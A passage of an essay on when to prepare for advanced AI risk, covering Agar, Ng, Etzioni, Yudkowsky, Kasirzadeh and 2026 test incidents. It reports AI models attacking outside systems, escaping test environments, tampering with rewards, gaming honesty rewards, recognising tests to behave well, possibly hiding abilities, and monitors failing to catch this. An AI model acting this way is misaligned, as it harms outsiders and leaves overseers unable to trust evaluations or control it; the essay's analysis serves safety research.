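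Electric car batteries were his example of a problem that people should expect to solve. The best electric car of 2015 went 435 kilometres on a charge, and perhaps nobody yet knew how to build one that would go 600. But battery designers only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing, so a city planner could reasonably count on longer ranges. Nobody should build a cage for a live Tyrannosaurus in the hope that someone will invent time travel, however, because no existing trend in technology leads to it.

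Agar grouped the control of AI with batteries. He expected machines to become capable of acting in the world gradually. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar called such systems clumsy agents. If a clumsy agent had a bad goal, its behavior would reveal it. For example, an agent built to study cancer might advise people to smoke, and programmers could then correct it. Agar thought people would get many attempts at this, so machines would have had a long moral education by the time they were skilled enough to be dangerous. Since the solution would come from progress in AI, delaying that progress would also delay the solution.

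The incidents of 2026 partly support this. The agents that attacked outsiders were clumsy in Agar's sense, and newer models behaved better in later tests. But the UK AI Security Institute suspects that some of that improvement came from models recognizing that they were being tested, which would not be the kind of correction Agar had in mind.

Agar also expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code". A language model has no line of code that contains its goals, so developers have to retrain it and then check whether the retraining worked. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers still understand little about how their models work, and that tools for looking inside them can produce plausible but misleading explanations.

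The battery comparison is also incomplete. Batteries improve because companies employ people to improve them, and drivers pay for the extra range. Customers will also pay for an AI system that follows instructions, so companies may well solve part of the control problem in the ordinary course of business. But customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people. It is reasonable to expect that someone will find a solution only if enough people are working on one, so that expectation does not justify neglecting the work.

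A second attempt also requires somebody to stop after a bad first result. Swoboda and colleagues note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause in AI development that an open letter called for in 2023. Competition gives each company a reason to play down a bad result and continue. The lead time therefore has to include the time companies and governments need to reach an agreement, which may take longer than the engineering.

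Agar's last argument was that AI research would bring great benefits, such as personalised cancer treatment, and that these justified a small risk. Similarly, a morning jog can be a sensible habit even though it slightly raises a person's chance of a heart attack that day. The argument works if the risk is small enough, but Agar described the risk only as "very improbable".

Price (2024) suggests in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole human species. Ng's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is about the same, so Ng could accept Price's principle and still see little reason to act. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50% is about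 five million times higher.

One objection is that such a low bar would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough catastrophe. Price replies that the probabilities in this debate are very far from tiny. Many experts' estimates support him, but because his reply depends on them, his principle can't settle the matter for someone who, like Ng, thinks the estimates are wrong.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

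Preparing early may also do harm in the present. In 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, its two main complaints were that talk of doomsday fuels a race between nations to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that it lets a narrow group of technology executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The editorial called for discussion of the harms AI was already doing.

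Swoboda and colleagues examined each premise of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, and found little evidence for it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. Politicians did not obviously neglect present harms. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Google searches about AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction increased. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check most of the evidence themselves.

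Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individual people in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

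Reading headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability, adjusted for the number of tests, of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

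| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
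| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference did not appear in the larger third experiment, where all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

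A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, overstates the study's findings by concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants read a few headlines and gave their ratings in the same survey, so the study can't detect the effect of years of news coverage. Ratings also don't force people to prioritize. A person can give two problems nine out of ten each, but a regulator with one free inspector has to choose between them.

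Ng and the Nature editorial were mainly concerned with what policymakers do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but says it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was also more careful than the LessWrong post. She told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

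People who want early preparation may have a different reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around extinction have not kept the public mobilised, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They find that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

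### Four questions inside "near-term" and "long-term"

The quarrel over distraction assumes that concerns about AI divide neatly into near-term and long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that these labels run together four separate questions:

- Capability: does the concern involve existing AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impact: will the effects on society come soon or much later?
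- Certainty: do people understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the concern involve harm at any scale, or only very large harm?

Each of these is a matter of degree, and the answers can come in any combination. The table applies them to three concerns.

| Concern | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a company's servers | Existing | Immediate | High | Modest |
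| AI that relies on personal data gradually changes what people regard as private | Existing | Over decades | Fairly low | Possibly large |
| A superintelligence takes control | Far beyond existing | Unknown date, then permanent | Low | Extreme |

The second row is easy to overlook if people sort themselves into two camps. Those who work on present systems tend to study their immediate effects, while those who think about the distant future tend to study advanced systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone say most of their own research is on the later effects of fairly ordinary AI, which neither camp tends to study.

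In his Mars remark, Ng went from the fact that human-level machines do not exist to doubting that anyone could work on them productively. But researchers can sometimes learn definite things about machines that nobody has built. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, for example, proved what happens when a system maximises an incomplete objective, and they did not need a superintelligence to do it. Applying such a theorem to real systems is much harder, so Ng's doubt still has some force.

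Part of the disagreement is moral. Someone who thinks the worst-off people alive today should come first will probably work on unfair algorithms no matter when human-level AI arrives. No forecast or lead time would prove that person wrong.

### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

Some researchers think that present harms can lead to catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) looked at how ordinary AI could increase existential risks from other sources. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops the idea much further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). In the usual account, which she calls decisive, a superintelligence causes a sudden disaster. In her alternative, the accumulative account, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

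In a simple model of gradual decline, society starts with 100 points of resilience. Disruptions from AI remove 5 points a year and repairs restore 3, so it loses 2 points a year, and no single year looks alarming. At the start, society can easily survive a shock that removes 40 points. After 30 years it has only 40 points left, and the same shock destroys it. If people cut the yearly damage from 5 points to 3 at the start, resilience stays at 100. If they wait 25 years to make the same cut, resilience stays at 50, and society survives a 40-point shock with only 10 points left.

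Kasirzadeh's own example is set in 2040. AI-written propaganda has made sensible public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and already unstable markets crash. People no longer know which news to believe, so efforts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. All this happens without superintelligent AI, and it does not depend on the AI systems wanting anything.

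Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but weaker evidence for a collapse that nobody could reverse, because most of those economies and supply chains recovered. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build and test models of how such disruptions interact, and that they don't know which early signs would show that a collapse was near.

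If she is right, subtracting lead time from arrival date no longer works as it stands, because an accumulating danger has no single arrival date. Resilience is easier to protect than to rebuild, so every year of delay does some harm, even when the final shock is decades away. Reducing fraud, propaganda and break-ins today would also be preparation for the distant catastrophe, so there would be less need to choose between addressing present and future harms.

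Kasirzadeh recommends separate institutions for gradual and sudden routes to catastrophe. A network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find would address the gradual route, and central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, would address the sudden one. Some measures, such as securing power grids against hackers, would serve both. Others would help with present harms only. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data, an example from Swoboda and colleagues, may help people whom a model treats unfairly now but might do nothing to keep a more capable system under control.

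## Whether the danger would be recognised in time

Waiting to prepare for human-level AI works only if people see it coming early enough. If preparation takes ten years, they need at least ten years' warning.

### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, who had argued in 2016 that superhuman AI was no threat, asked in a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review what would alert people that superintelligence was close. He called these warning signs canaries, after the birds that coal miners took underground because bad air killed the birds first. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, an online post, reprints the article with a critic's objections between the paragraphs.

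A warning sign is useful only if it appears before human-level AI does. Etzioni therefore ruled out the full Turing test, since he thought a machine that passed it would already be at human level. He also ruled out victories at Go and other games, because human engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem. After these exclusions, he had four signs left.

| Warning sign | What Etzioni was waiting for | Position in late 2026 |
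|---|---|---|
| Machines that formulate their own learning problems | A machine that turns a motive into a learning plan, sets targets, collects data and uses feedback | Partly here: coding agents can plan and run training experiments, usually after a person sets the goal |
| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, including in unusual situations | Partly here: driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, within limited areas |
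| AI doctors | Something close to a doctor's ability across a wide range of tasks | Partly here: chatbots can question a patient and suggest a diagnosis, but people still do the job |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Here |

Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on bag "because it is too large", and asked what to do. Alexa couldn't answer. He found it hard to believe that a machine that couldn't work out what "it" referred to was about to take over the world. Any leading chatbot now handles the question easily. Machines have also passed the full Turing test, which he had ruled out as a warning sign because it would come too late. By his reasoning, human-level AI has already arrived, but that is still a minority view.

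People can disagree about whether the other three canaries have died. Someone impressed by driverless taxis can say that the canary for driverless cars died some time ago, and a sceptic can reply that these taxis are confined to a few cities, while human drivers are not.

Etzioni also expected "ample time" between the death of a canary and human-level AI, enough to design robust off-switches and decide on red lines. His critic thought this inconsistent, because an AI doctor would need so many abilities that human-level AI would follow soon after, while preparation might take many years. The critic compared the plan to withholding money from disease control until a local epidemic has begun to spread.

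*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about the same article, argues in his favour that people would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before putting self-driving cars and AI doctors into ordinary use. That is plausible for cars, because a city would not tolerate taxis that kept hitting people. But conversation, the first of Etzioni's warning signs to appear, required the least safety work, because a chatbot can become popular while it is still unreliable.

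### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued three years before Etzioni's article that no list of signs would warn people in time. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

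Yudkowsky argues that people look to one another to decide whether they are in an emergency, while everyone tries to look calm. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. He predicted that AI would produce many signs of danger but no shared signal that would let people act on them without looking foolish.

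One of his reasons is that an impressive result always has two explanations. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that a computer could play great chess without much general ability. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 can be explained in the same two ways. AI researchers had expected machines to solve problems of that kind last, so the proof may show that AI is far ahead of schedule, or that mathematics suits machines better than people thought.

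Another reason is that even the people closest to an invention often can't see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these cases because they ended in surprise, and he grants that other people said "fifty years" and were right. He argues that both groups had the same evidence, which was that they didn't know how to do it.

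A reader's comment under the essay models this as rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, even the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls, so the player gets no warning despite making no mistake. The model fits progress that depends on a missing idea, as lasting memory may, but it fits steady trends much less well. For example, anyone who follows METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI can finish gets some notice of what is coming.

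Yudkowsky also tested experts' confidence at a conference where well-known researchers were agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one person named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking them, and another named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a word like "it" refers to. The best score at the time was 50 to 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%. The prediction still held, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, but the result was much closer to 80% than the forecaster probably expected.

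Yudkowsky's prediction of continuing disagreement has held up well. In 2026 academics argued in Nature about whether human-level AI had already arrived, which is far from shared alarm. His account of embarrassment has held up less well, because company heads now warn of disaster in public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some of the company's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky would probably not find this reassuring, because he had allowed that people might overcome their embarrassment once the signs became blatant, but thought this would happen "very soon before the end".

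### Acting before the main disputes are settled

In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving wrote that several of the most basic debates about AI remain unresolved and that people can't expect to resolve them until it is too late to change course. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and he wants a pause in AI development now.

Some of the disputes seem to be of this kind. People can use theory and weaker models to study whether a system much more capable than they are would stay under their control, but the direct test is to build one. Evidence has done much to resolve other disputes. In 2014 people could only speculate about whether a machine without malice would attack strangers to finish a task. The test incidents of 2026 settled that question while people could still shut the agents down. Irving's claim is strongest for systems that people could not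 shut down.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the scientific panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute after winning a Fields Medal, was much more worried. The case for joining doesn't depend on agreeing about the size of the risk. If mathematicians lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This assumes they could achieve such a reduction, which is as uncertain as the risk.

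The International AI Safety Report calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. Some mistaken measures are easier to undo than others. A government can repeal a reporting rule that proves pointless, so weak evidence is enough to justify one. A long halt to AI research would delay medicines and other benefits for people who need them now, so it needs a stronger case.

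### What the tests missed in 2026

Yudkowsky was writing about signs that anyone could see. Developers have a better source of warnings, because they can test a model before they release it. But AISI says tests for misalignment are still at an early stage. Testers can find out whether a model is able to break into a server by giving it one to attack. It is harder to find out whether the model would do so against its instructions, because testers have to create a situation where it might, and then decide whether its behaviour there predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

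Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents showed. In its September assessment, Anthropic explains that it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added such an exercise, and expects that other gaps remain.

There had been warning signs. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a business exercise after calling price-fixing unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' passwords. Anthropic had published milder cases of both faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, in the reports that accompany its models. But it had no reason to think the same faults would lead a model to attack real companies.

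Training also produced warnings, but developers did not act on all of them. They train models on many practice tasks and reward success, so a badly made task may reward cheating. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and fixed the tasks. In April it stopped changing its practice tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated monitor's warning about a bad task as a false alarm, so the task stayed in use.

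To learn how much these flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that invited cheating. In simulations the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the hacking simulations. This suggests that the share of faulty practice tasks could provide an early warning before a model is finished. The warning would be incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

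Monitoring during use can catch what earlier tests miss, but only if it is switched on. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the 2026 incidents was a lack of monitoring. The type of monitor also matters. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the victims as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

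### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders much less often in later tests, which would be reassuring if the models behaved the same way outside tests. The tests may overstate the danger if a model treats its surroundings as simulated and does things it would avoid in reality, or understate it if a model treats the situation as an examination of its conduct and behaves unusually well.

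Anthropic credits better training and AISI suspects that models have become better at recognising tests, but neither is certain. Anthropic found no single root cause of the original fault and says that building tests that predict behaviour in real use is an unsolved problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment. The later Anthropic models mentioned a possible alignment test more often than Mythos 5 did and were better at naming the purpose of the exercise when the researchers asked directly.

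In the published results, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and voiced suspicion of an alignment test in 2%. Opus 5 made such an attack in 1%. As a rough check, if the two models had the same tendencies and never attacked once they suspected a test, Mythos 5 would have attacked in about 61% of the runs in which it suspected nothing (60 ÷ 0.98). Opus 5 would then have had to suspect a test in more than 98% of its runs to attack in only 1%. Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole difference, which favours at least some real improvement. But models don't write down everything they notice, so Mythos 5 may have suspected a test more often than it said. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test.

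A model's reasons for holding back may be a better warning than its score. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, and its more capable successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, sometimes attacked. Testers who had looked only at GPT-5.5's score would not have expected this. Järviniemi and colleagues think such obstacles may partly explain why attacks became more common as models became more capable.

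Testers also cannot dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model's output described the situation as a simulation. OpenAI found such descriptions in 0.76% of its internal use of its models, where the work was real. A model that behaves badly only when it treats its situation as simulated will therefore sometimes behave badly during real work.

### Thresholds in place of dates

Yudkowsky had a test for people who say they will start work later. Anyone with a real plan to wait should be able to produce a schedule showing what they will do, when they will start and how much time that leaves before the danger arrives. Someone with no schedule is probably procrastinating.

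A capability threshold is a schedule of this kind, based on abilities instead of dates. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people leave a building when the alarm sounds partly because they have practised doing so since childhood, and that they could also practise responding to a chosen advance in AI, even if the choice were fairly arbitrary. The people involved would then only need to agree that a model has passed the test, which is much easier than agreeing that AGI is near.

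Anthropic's policy on biology sets a lower threshold for help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested it against an earlier version of the lower threshold by having people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. Its policy required safeguards in that case, so it released Opus 4 with filters that block help with such weapons and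 with tighter security against theft of the model.

This alarm may have been premature. The novices' results in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggest that a good written plan is not enough to produce a weapon. But a false alarm at this stage does little harm beyond the filters sometimes refusing a biologist's legitimate question. The policy handles the evidence dilemma sensibly because it responds to fairly weak evidence with a fairly mild measure.

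The higher threshold is harder to test. Nobody can safely ask a model to help create a new pathogen and then check whether the pathogen works, so evaluators have to judge from related tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Evaluators can see the threshold approaching when ability rises a little with each model, but after a jump they may find that a finished model is already well past it.

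Even without a jump, the amount of warning depends on the speed of progress:

warning time = distance between the trigger and the danger ÷ speed of progress

Epoch AI's index of general ability gives a rough idea of how much warning a trigger might provide, though it doesn't measure skill in biology. Suppose a developer sets its trigger 12 points below the dangerous level. The top score rose by 12.5 points in the ten months to June 2026, and at that speed the developer would have nearly ten months to prepare. The score then rose by 11.5 points in five months, and at that speed the developer would have about five. If progress speeds up, a trigger that was early enough when the developer chose it can become too late.

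### Amodei's wait between generations

Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed legislation that would slow AI progress. It would make risk assessments compulsory for the leading developers, require outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

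The wait is meant for the moment when an intelligence explosion might begin. If a new model immediately starts improving the next one, people have no time to discover its faults, and any fault might affect its successor. A compulsory wait would also help with competition. Anthropic distinguishes between one company choosing to put safety ahead of speed and coordination across the whole industry, which has to be verifiable. In the spring of 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work on its own initiative. But a company takes a much larger business risk if it holds back its best model for three months while its rivals don't.

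Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on what people need to do in that time. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainer took place between July 25 and 28, 2026, and both institutions published their analyses on October 23, 87 days after it ended. A 90-day wait would therefore have been just long enough to understand one known incident, with almost no time left to fix the cause. It would not have helped with the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic did not discover until August.

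The wait of two or three months also has a security drawback, because that is a large part of the lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones in hacking. The wait may be worthwhile if the leading companies use the time to repair vulnerable software, but otherwise defenders lose some of their advantage.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example through requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford. The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei runs one of the companies that would help define the rules, and a rich company can more easily pay for outside tests and resident evaluators. But the wait would most hinder whichever company has the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, and a rule that benefits its author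 can still prevent accidents. Sacks's objection is still a good reason to let someone other than the leading developers decide which models count as "much stronger".

### When a trigger still needs a date

Triggers work best where people can measure the ability and already have the safeguard, as with biology filters. Ng could think that dangerous models are decades away and Irving that they are nearly here, and both could accept a rule that switches on a filter when a test shows that a model has the dangerous ability. If Ng is right, the rule would impose almost no burden for decades.

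Ability thresholds work less well for misalignment, because they depend on models showing evaluators what they can do. A model that recognised a test and had some reason to do badly could hide an ability, just as a model may hide a bad tendency by behaving well. Developers would then need evidence from outside the tests, such as what a model does in ordinary use.

To prevent a lasting loss of control, a policy can require a developer to prove, before training a superintelligent system, that the system will stay under human control. Nobody yet knows how to prove this. If the research takes fifteen years and the policy's threshold gives one year's warning, the developer will have to stop for fourteen years or break its commitment, while its competitors press it to continue. The only way to avoid that choice is to start the research long before any model reaches the threshold, and deciding how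 early to start requires a forecast.
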